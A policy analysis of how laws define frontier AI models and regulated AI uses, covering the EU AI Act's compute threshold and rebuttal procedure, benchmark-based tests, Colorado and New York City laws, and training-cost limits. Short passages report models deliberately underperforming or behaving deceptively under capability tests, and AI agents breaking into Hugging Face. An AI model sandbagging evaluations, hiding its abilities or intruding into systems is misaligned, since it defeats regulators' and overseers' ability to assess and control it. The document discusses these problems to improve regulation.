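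Meanwhile, the Act relies on its presumption at 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission can amend. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. If it is under, they must keep tracking the total, since later training could push it over.

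The guidelines also say that, without a delegated act, only compute triggers the duty to notify. Suppose efficient algorithms let a developer match the best model in the world using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer's model would have high-impact capabilities under the Act's definition, and the guidelines treat a model as classified from the moment it meets that definition. But the developer would have no duty to tell the Commission, and no official test to check whether its model met the definition.

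Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is well behind the leading models. The developer has the burden of proof and should send benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. The guidelines strongly advise it to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission has to send a draft decision and hear the developer's response.

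According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that files an argument keeps its duties until the Commission tells it that the argument has been accepted. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

Designation works in the other direction. The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

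- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools
- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it
- the number of registered end users

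In its guidance on agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". No item on the list has a fixed weight, so the Commission can discount parameters and compute as they become less informative. The route is also wider than the capability test because a model can qualify through equivalent impact, so a mediocre model with very many users could in principle be designated.

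Starting six months after the Commission designates a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose model was classified through the compute presumption. That developer makes its case against the classification at notification, when its model is newest and probably closest to the frontier.

### Has anyone used rebuttal or designation?

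By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had accepted a rebuttal or designated a model. The lack of any sign is weak evidence about rebuttals, because the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish does not reveal them. A model would be missing from the list if its developer's rebuttal had succeeded, and would look like any other entry if the rebuttal had failed.

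Both routes may be unused for ordinary reasons. The rules on models became enforceable only on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has also put off some of the groundwork. In February, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported on an internal document that gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designating models. And few companies would want to tell a regulator that their new model is far behind its rivals.

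Rebuttals may become more common. Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reported that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the coming months. Many of these will be well behind the leaders, and rebuttal was designed for such models. The Commission would then have to decide many cases individually, without an agreed test.

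### What an official test could look like

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) proposed such a test in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it isn't Commission policy.

They took the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. With each score written as a fraction from 0 to 1, the result was

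S = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A regulator then picks a reference model on the border of the category. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, which gave a threshold of 0.99. To save money, a developer would run MMLU-Pro first and stop if its model scored below 65%. Otherwise, the model would take GPQA-diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that got through would need the remaining tests, which in the full proposal include two expensive ones for agents.

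A hypothetical model that scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval would have a total of 0.97, so the definition would narrowly exclude it. With 46% on GPQA-diamond, its total would be 1.01 and it would be covered. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so two more correct answers would change the model's legal status. Every threshold has borderline cases, but a developer that counts its FLOP twice by the same method should get the same number, whereas a language model's answers vary from run to run. The proposal therefore averages three runs on most of the benchmarks.

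The proposal measures general ability, and none of its four benchmarks tests whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says that benchmarks used for classification should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. These benchmarks probably do reasonably well on the first two, but they would do badly at finding a biology model that was dangerous but poor at everything else. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own definition and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, meeting any one of which would be enough for a model to qualify.

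### When a named ability becomes common

The phrase "substantially lowering the barrier" in the executive order needs a point of comparison, which the order didn't give. If a new model is compared with free models that already give non-experts a lot of help with a biological weapon, one with the same ability hardly lowers the barrier any further, so the definition would cover fewer models as the danger spread. A court might instead compare the model with having no AI at all, and then the definition would cover more ordinary models every year.

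The clause on software flaws shows how quickly an ability can go from forecast to product. Sexton reports that by spring 2026 the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were so good at attacking and defending computer systems that both companies limited access to selected organizations, to give those organizations time to fix flaws. If cheaper models catch up, the clause would cover many more developers. That wider coverage would suit a law against dangerous abilities, but not one meant for a few leading companies.

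The order's definition also required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters, an input measure that goes out of date in the same way as a compute threshold. A distilled model with eight billion would have been outside the definition no matter how well it could find and exploit software flaws.

### When the frontier moves on

A legal definition that compares a model with the best models never needs a new number, but it can stop covering a model that people still use. The Remote Labor Index shows how fast this could happen. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting,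 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

If this index alone decided which models were at the frontier, nearly any model that scored above 2.5% in November 2026 would have qualified under the Forum's twelve-month rule. A year later the bar would be about 41%, and the two models at 21% would drop out even though they could still do everything they could do before.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the EU update the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. They expect some models to lose their high-impact status as the threshold rises, and they accept this. They say little about models that remain dangerous after losing that status, since they set out only to measure what the Act defines. A legislature could avoid the problem by keeping duties in place for as long as a covered model stays on the market.

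The best argument for letting models drop out of a definition is that regulators worry about the frontier largely because nobody knows what the newest models can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a definition built on that idea, in which a model leaves the category once regulators understand it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act works similarly. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals, and a company needs a licence to make one that isn't on it. This is a reasonable basis for dropping a model that regulators have studied and found harmless. But twelve months can pass without anyone studying a model, and regulators may understand a model well and conclude that it is dangerous.

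Twelve-month rules also depend on the pace of progress, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown would leave very few systems covered. This would clearly happen under the Forum's wording. If progress stopped completely, no new model would outperform those already a year old, and the category would empty. Under Brundage and colleagues' own wording, the number of covered companies would instead grow during a long stall, because any company that caught up with the leaders would be no more than a year behind them.

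The AI Act's phrase "the most advanced models" doesn't specify how many models it covers. In May 2026, Sexton listed seven models as the frontier, each from a different company, including France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. Another analyst could easily have listed only three. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator, who has to draw a line between the weakest model in the leading group and the strongest one outside it.

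### When benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models have almost no room left to improve on it. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest calling a benchmark saturated once the three most capable models are all within one percentage point of the highest possible score. That score may be below 100%, because some questions have wrong answers in the key.

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. HumanEval came out in 2021, and Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it was plausibly saturated by May 2025. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024 as a harder replacement for an older test, and a year later they thought it might be almost saturated too. The top score on the Remote Labor Index is only 41.3%, but if it rises by as many points again in the next year, it will reach about 80%.

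When leading models saturate the benchmarks, the formula gives them nearly the same total. A model that answers every question correctly gets 4.90, and one that answers 99% correctly on every benchmark gets 4.80. A new model's total can't go above 4.90 however much better it is, so a regulator trying to identify "the most advanced models" would be ranking them by noise.

Saturation is less of a problem for a test tied to a fixed year, at least at first. GPT-4o's total of 0.99 is far below the ceiling, so the same benchmarks could still show whether a new model had passed the 2024 level. The clause in SB 1047 would have remained testable in this way, and it would have covered more models as algorithms improved.

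Old benchmarks also become unreliable because their questions leak into training data, so a weak model can score well by having seen the answers. The SB 1047 clause called for benchmarks in common use for state-of-the-art models, and those change. A regulator applying it in 2026 might have chosen a benchmark such as the Remote Labor Index, which didn't exist in 2024. The regulator would then have had to find a 2024 model, get it running again and test it. Since the best agent of October 2025 scored only 2.5%, the older model would probably have scored close to zero, and almost any new model would have beaten it. For a fixed-year test to last, a regulator would need to preserve its reference models and keep a private set of questions at about their level.

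### Testing too late, or not hard enough

Because a model's abilities become clear only after training, a law that relies on tests alone can't require precautions any earlier. Developers may also use a new model internally before anyone outside the company has tested it. The EU and the SB 1047 draft both dealt with this by accepting forecasts. But forecasts are unreliable, and Hobbhahn and colleagues call predicting capabilities from training compute "still elusive".

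Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. The executive order counted abilities that a model "could be easily modified" to show, which was sensible but set no limit on how much effort a tester should make. The Joint Research Centre proposal standardizes the effort. Models answer questions with step-by-step reasoning and no worked examples, and agents get a standard scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that this is enough because the Act only requires comparing models, not finding each one's best possible performance. But researchers who ran the same models in several scaffolds found that the rankings barely agreed on some benchmarks. If the standard scaffold suits one company's model and not another's, the comparison will be wrong too.

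Developers could also underperform on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions and replace the developer's score with the regulator's if the regulator got a much better result with the same method. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would notice. That deterrent seems weak, since a company could advertise what its full product can do and send the regulator the lower score from the standard test. Hidden questions and the regulator's own test runs would be more reliable but cost the regulator more.

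A model may itself deliberately underperform on a capability test. In a set of commentaries on legal definitions from Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point to reports that some models behave deceptively under testing, and to speculation that more sophisticated models could hide their abilities. This is a particular problem for the executive order's example of evading human control through deception, because a model that was very good at this would also be the most likely to hide it from a test. Secret tests and monitoring after release would help. Keeping a compute threshold alongside the capability test would also help, because a model can't make its training run look smaller by behaving differently in an evaluation.

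### Arguments over words

Even when nobody sues, unclear definitions lead cautious companies to comply with rules that don't apply to them and others to break the law without realizing it. Lenhart and colleagues note that the AI Act covers models that "competently" perform a wide range of tasks, but the Commission's guidelines never explain how well a model must perform to meet that standard. They also describe a dispute, during the drafting of the EU's code of practice, over whether risks such as discriminating against or misleading people could count as systemic. The Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, but much older software can also discriminate or mislead people.

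In the United States, vague terms are riskier for regulators now that courts don't have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses what would happen if Congress passed SB 1047's clause as federal law. Companies could challenge any figure an agency set for how much compute matched the 2024 level each year, unless the statute clearly let the agency set one. Even then, the agency might be limited to considering compute. Congress could give it broader discretion, but a very broad grant might exceed constitutional limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate.

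A legislature can reduce this risk by setting a general standard in the statute and expressly telling an agency to write the tests. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, and to base the definition on abilities relevant to the risks the law addresses rather than on general performance. Sexton also wants federal officials to have this authority.

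Brundage and colleagues chose their one-year rule for research and policy discussion because it focuses on what systems can do. They admit that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They say that any threshold written into an auditing law should be adjustable. They also suggest letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions, which would spare harmless systems a full audit. The EU's rebuttal procedure could do this if the Commission decided cases quickly. But Article 52 of the Act sets no deadline for answering a developer's argument, and the developer has to meet its full duties while it waits.

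## Do definitions based on use last longer?

Definitions based on use hold up well when algorithms improve. A law on hiring or lending software covers a tool because of the decision it is used for, so nobody has to estimate its training compute or compare it with the best models. These laws have gone out of date for other reasons. Lawmakers have had to redefine AI, add uses they hadn't foreseen, and decide how large a part a system must play in a decision before the law applies.

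### What a lending rule can ignore

A bank might approve loans with a statistical formula that has 20 weights, fitted to a million past loans in 100 passes through the data. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP, using the rule of thumb for language models of six operations per weight for each example. Another bank might use a frontier model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP to assess applications. The second system took more than 10^16 times as much computation to train, but a wrongly refused applicant is equally badly off at either bank.

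A rule that makes banks explain refusals doesn't need to count FLOP. It still applies if a bank switches to a cheaper distilled model, gives the model tools, or lets it reason for longer. But the rule does need to specify which software and decisions it covers, and how large a part the software must play in those decisions.

### How the EU dropped its list of techniques

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique listed in an annex. The annex grouped the techniques into three categories: machine learning, including deep learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, including search and optimization methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list by delegated act.

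The list's main problem was that it was too broad. Ordinary software has used statistics and search for decades, so a sales forecast could have counted as AI. In December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states, cut the list to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The final Act has no list. Its definition closely follows one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised in November 2023.

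| Text | What makes a system AI | Its objectives | Outputs named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "Human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| EU proposal, 2021 | A technique on the list | "Human-defined" | The same, plus content |
| OECD, 2023 | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | "Explicit or implicit" | The same, plus content |
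| EU AI Act, 2024 | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | "Explicit or implicit" | The same, plus content |

The OECD added "content" to its definition, which made clear that it covers systems that write text or make images. It also replaced "human-defined", which allowed for systems that pick up objectives from training data without a person stating them. Both changes responded to new technology, but neither depends on a particular method, so the new wording should last longer than a list of techniques.

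The definition now relies on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software. Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some systems built on linear or logistic regression, two old statistical methods. The first bank's formula might therefore fall outside the AI Act, even though credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In that case, the applicant's protection under the Act would depend on which method the bank chose.

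Colorado's newest law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), avoids this problem by not defining AI. It covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output for making, guiding or assisting a decision about an individual. Both banks' tools fit this definition. A definition this broad needs exceptions, and the law excludes 14 kinds of technology, from calculators to web hosting. It excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models, so techniques matter again, though only in an exception. If an office-software company adds a language model to its spreadsheet program, a landlord who uses that feature to rank tenants loses the exclusion.

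### When a product has no single purpose

The 2021 proposal would have counted ChatGPT as an AI system, because it listed deep learning among its techniques and "content" among its outputs. The difficulty was that it assigned most duties according to a system's intended purpose, and a chatbot that can write poems, mark essays and assess job applicants has no single purpose to classify.

Lenhart and colleagues say that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 suddenly forced lawmakers to fit such systems into a framework built for narrow uses. The Council had anticipated some of this, since the position it adopted within a week of the release already had a section on general-purpose AI. But the institutions argued until the last minute of the negotiations about what to do. The Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models, the Council preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct,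 and the Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models.

The final Act keeps the list of high-risk uses and adds a chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, a category that depends on capability, have further duties. The EU added a second kind of definition because a list of purposes could not cover general-purpose AI.

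### China's rules for each kind of service

China has regulated AI one type of service at a time. Its main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued each of these rules with other agencies:

| Rule | In force | Services covered | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate content, or to dispatch workers | Let users turn off personalized recommendations |
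| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Services that generate or edit text, images, voices, video or virtual scenes | Label synthetic media; get consent before editing a person's face or voice |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public in China | Use lawful training data; respect intellectual property |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Services that generate or spread synthetic content | Add visible labels and labels hidden in a file's data |

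The deep synthesis provisions already listed text generation and question-and-answer dialogue, so they covered chatbots like ChatGPT when they took effect. Three months later, the regulator published a draft of the generative AI measures anyway. The earlier definition still fit the technology, but the duties attached to it mostly dealt with faked faces and voices, and did less to regulate where a chatbot's training data came from or what it might tell millions of users.

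Each Chinese rule is short and covers a recognizable product, so the regulator can write the next one quickly. In December 2025 it published a draft rule on chatbots that imitate human personalities. The drawback is that the rules overlap, so a company with one app that recommends videos, clones voices and answers questions has to follow several at once.

A legal definition that lists decisions about jobs, loans and housing doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to become emotionally dependent on it. In 2026 the Colorado legislature therefore passed a separate act for conversational AI services, which requires operators to estimate users' ages and have a protocol for responding to talk of suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

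### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a law based on use can fail even when its list of uses is clear. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

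The law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then defined that phrase narrowly. An employer is covered if it does any of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or similar output
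- gives that output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had reached

An employer can therefore decide whether the law applies by choosing how much weight to give the score. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, two employers could use identical models but have different legal duties. A job seeker could encounter the same tool at both and find a public audit at only one.

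That study tried to measure how many employers followed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

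The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is out of scope, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

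The study's sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students never submitted applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send to applicants later. The few employers that replied may also differ from the rest. But even a larger or better sample would not have shown how much weight an employer gives a score, because only the employer knows that.

In a December 2025 audit report, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to improve how it handles complaints and, where appropriate, to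 interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could help it check employers' claims to be exempt, but the three-part test would stay the same.

A simple change to the law would help more. The city could require every employer that uses a scoring tool to declare it and explain why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. The AI Act similarly requires providers that claim their system is exempt from the high-risk category to document their reasons.

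The rule's wording may also be going out of date. It was written for tools that produce a "simplified output" such as a score, tag or ranking. A language model can write a paragraph comparing two applicants without scoring either. An employer could argue that this is not a simplified output, even if it used the paragraph to decide who gets the interview.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it two years later. The 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which were those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor was one that an AI system generated, that assisted in making the decision, and that could change the outcome. That test was broad, since almost any score shown to a decision-maker could change the outcome.

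| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems, defined much as in the OECD's 2023 wording | Technology that uses computation on personal data to help decide about a person |
| Role in the decision | Assists, and is capable of altering the outcome | More than a minor factor, and affects the outcome |
| Fields | Education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same, without legal services |
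| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, allow corrections and human review |
| Start date | February 2026, later moved to June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Colorado never implemented the first law. After the legislature postponed it, the law faced a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the change to worries about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and an EU agreement to delay the AI Act. Those worries led Colorado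 to set up a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the new approach. The original sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by xAI might delay the new law too.

None of these reasons has to do with better algorithms. Lawmakers mainly changed how large a part the software must play and what companies must do about it. They barely changed the list of fields, and technical progress hadn't made the old definition miss anything.

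Under the new test, a system's output "materially influences" a decision only if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. ZwillGen notes that it is no longer enough that the system could have affected the decision. The law also requires developers to tell their customers about updates that are likely to change a tool's outputs in a way that matters for its intended use. If a developer puts a stronger model into a hiring tool, the tool stays covered and the developer must tell its customers about such a change.

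### How much does the software decide?

A law that covered every decision made with any help from software would cover nearly all office work, so most use-based laws include a test of human involvement. Suppose a recruiter carefully reads 40 job applications, each with an AI-generated score beside it. She understands how the scores work and is free to ignore them.

| Rule | Is the tool covered? |
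|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules her judgment |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Yes, because the score assists her and could alter the outcome |
| Colorado, 2026 law | If the score was more than a minor factor and affected who was hired |
| California's rules on automated decisions, from January 1, 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes. The exemption for minor roles doesn't apply to systems that profile people |

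Whether California's rules apply depends on a definition of human involvement, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If so, the tool doesn't "substantially replace" human decision-making and the rules don't apply. An employer can meet these conditions on paper while its reviewers approve every recommendation, and a regulator would notice only by looking closely at how they work.

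Colorado is trying to make its test easier to enforce. The statute lets the Attorney General write presumptions and examples for "materially influence". The August 2026 proposal offered a low and a high standard for what counts as more than a trivial factor, according to 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A revised draft in October adopted the second standard, probably the higher one, given that business groups supported it. That draft also presumes material influence whenever an output concerns the person, was reviewed by the decision-maker, and is "consistent with the outcome". A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently considered substantial other information.

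Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the tool still triggers it, so Crenshaw argues that the rule "penalizes accuracy".

Simple probability supports part of this objection. Suppose the tool and the reviewer each make a yes-or-no judgment independently, the tool is right with probability a, and the reviewer is right with probability b. They agree with probability

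ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the tool 60%, they agree on 58% of applicants. If a better model raises the tool's accuracy to 95%, they agree on 86%. The presumption then covers many more decisions, even though the reviewer ignores the tool in both cases. Better algorithms can therefore change the scope of a use-based law through its test of human involvement. Under the last part of New York's test, they narrow the scope instead, because the output of a tool that usually agrees with the reviewer rarely overrules her decision.

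But the presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and only the employer has records of how its staff made a decision. New York City left this question to employers, and nobody outside could check their answers. Crenshaw's alternative would replace the agreement trigger with a test of whether the reviewer had authority, understood the subject and looked at the evidence independently. That is close to California's test and has the same weakness. On the other side of the debate, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations told the Attorney General in October that the draft rules still let companies evade responsibility.

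Human involvement also tends to shrink as tools improve. If a tool is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 90%, an employer has good reason to tell reviewers not to overrule it. Colorado lets rejected applicants request meaningful human review where it is commercially reasonable, and its definition requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output". As models improve, employers will have to pay for independent judgment that is less accurate on average than the software's. This review may still be worthwhile, because a reviewer can catch unusual cases and errors that the software makes consistently, but it will be harder to justify.

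### One agent, many purposes

Suppose a company buys a general-purpose AI agent sold as an office assistant. The agent screens job applicants on Monday and trades shares with the company's spare cash on Tuesday, with no change to its software in between.

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a general office assistant isn't high-risk. But anyone who changes such a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the company uses the agent to screen applicants, it might have to document and assess a system whose inner workings it can't see. Lenhart and colleagues cite an example from Boine and Rolnick, in which a teacher uses a language model to evaluate students. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would become the provider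 of a high-risk system. Share trading isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so the company's use of the agent on Tuesday doesn't raise this question.

Colorado's law depends on what the customer does with the system. A company that uses an agent to assess applicants is a "deployer", which must notify them in advance and explain a rejection within 30 days. It isn't a deployer when it uses the same agent to trade shares, because a share trade is not a decision about a person's access to a job, loan or home. This suits agents better than a permanent label for the product, since the law applies to each decision.

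The maker of the agent has few duties in Colorado unless it marketed, configured or licensed the agent for such decisions. The company must explain a rejection to the applicant, but it has to include details such as the data used only to the extent that the maker supplied them. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require businesses that build products on other companies' language models to collect documentation from the models' developers and pass it on. In the draft's example, this duty also depends on how the business markets or licenses its product. An applicant screened by an off-the-shelf assistant may therefore learn that software was involved, but little about how it works.

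An exclusion for chatbots could leave the applicant with even less protection. The 2026 law excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language if two conditions hold. The technology must not be marketed, configured or "intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit that use. Suppose a landlord asks an ordinary chatbot which applicant to choose, even though its acceptable use policy prohibits this. If "a person" includes the landlord, the exclusion doesn't apply, because he intended that use. If it means only the chatbot's supplier, the law doesn't cover the chatbot, and the applicant has no right to an explanation. The 2024 law had a similar exclusion, but it didn't apply if the chatbot was in fact a substantial factor in a decision.

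An agent might also choose a use on its own. If a manager tells it to clear a hiring backlog, it might score the applicants without being asked. The company would still have used the scores, but it could not have notified applicants in advance because it didn't know the scoring would happen.

One solution would be to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its maker blocks the listed uses. Lenhart and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a maker can't foresee every context, and tuning a separate model for each one would defeat the purpose of a general-purpose model. A smaller step would be to require makers to enforce their own policies, for example by having an agent stop and warn the user before it ranks job applicants. Writing a prohibition takes almost no effort, so it shouldn't count for much under the law unless the maker also enforces it.

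### Before anyone uses the system

Use-based laws can't cover dangers that arise before a system has a use. Colorado doesn't count a company as a developer if it builds and uses a tool only for research that involves no consequential decisions, or if it builds a tool for internal purposes and doesn't offer it to others for such decisions. A company in the second group would still be a deployer if it used the tool on its own job applicants. China's generative AI measures don't apply to organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public. Rules like these don't require anyone to guard a new model's weights against theft, or to test whether it can help make a biological weapon, while it is still in the laboratory. SB 53 can apply before a model is finished, so it covers some of this period.

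A list of regulated uses also does little to stop criminals. Someone who wants to attack a power grid will not obey a rule to disclose their use of AI, and the attack is already illegal. The model's maker is better placed to intervene, but a law like Colorado's gives it duties only in connection with decisions such as hiring and lending. Such a law would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were not making decisions of that kind.

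The Center for Data Innovation argues that frontier laws should address catastrophic risks, while separate use-based laws address discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data. The first bank's lending formula supports that division, because a compute threshold low enough to cover its 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP would also cover almost every program that learns from data.

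## Do limits on training cost or company revenue help?

As computing gets cheaper and more models pass a fixed FLOP threshold, limits on training cost or company revenue keep small companies from having to comply. These limits don't help with capable models that stay below the threshold, and a limit on training cost can make that problem worse.

Revenue limits appeal partly because companies already know their revenue and auditors know how to check it. Nobody has to decide whether to count a failed training run or a teacher model's answers. Compute thresholds also began partly as tests of how much a developer could spend. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that only developers with tens of millions of dollars or more to spend can train the models that use the most compute, so a rule aimed at those models automatically exempts smaller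 developers. But that exemption lasts only as long as the compute stays expensive.

### How SB 1047 went from "or" to "and"

In May 2024, California's SB 1047 covered a model if it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, *or* if it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text covered a model, other than a fine-tuned version, only if it took more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train.

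Adding a second test with "or" can only bring more models into a law, and adding one with "and" can only take models out. Suppose one developer uses a better algorithm to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another waits for computing prices to fall and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for $80 million. The May version covers both models, and the final version covers neither.

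The change made no difference at first, because training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million in 2024, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The paper also notes that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new statute. This would have limited the agency's power to keep the law current. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP to keep up with better algorithms, the law still would not have covered a model of that size, because training it would have cost far less than $100 million.

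### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run is roughly

cost = F ÷ (3,600 × S) × P

where F is the training compute, S is the number of useful operations a chip performs each second, and P is the price of renting the chip for an hour. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price per FLOP halves, because rents fall to $1 or because chips become twice as fast for the same rent, the run costs $70 million and drops below the floor.

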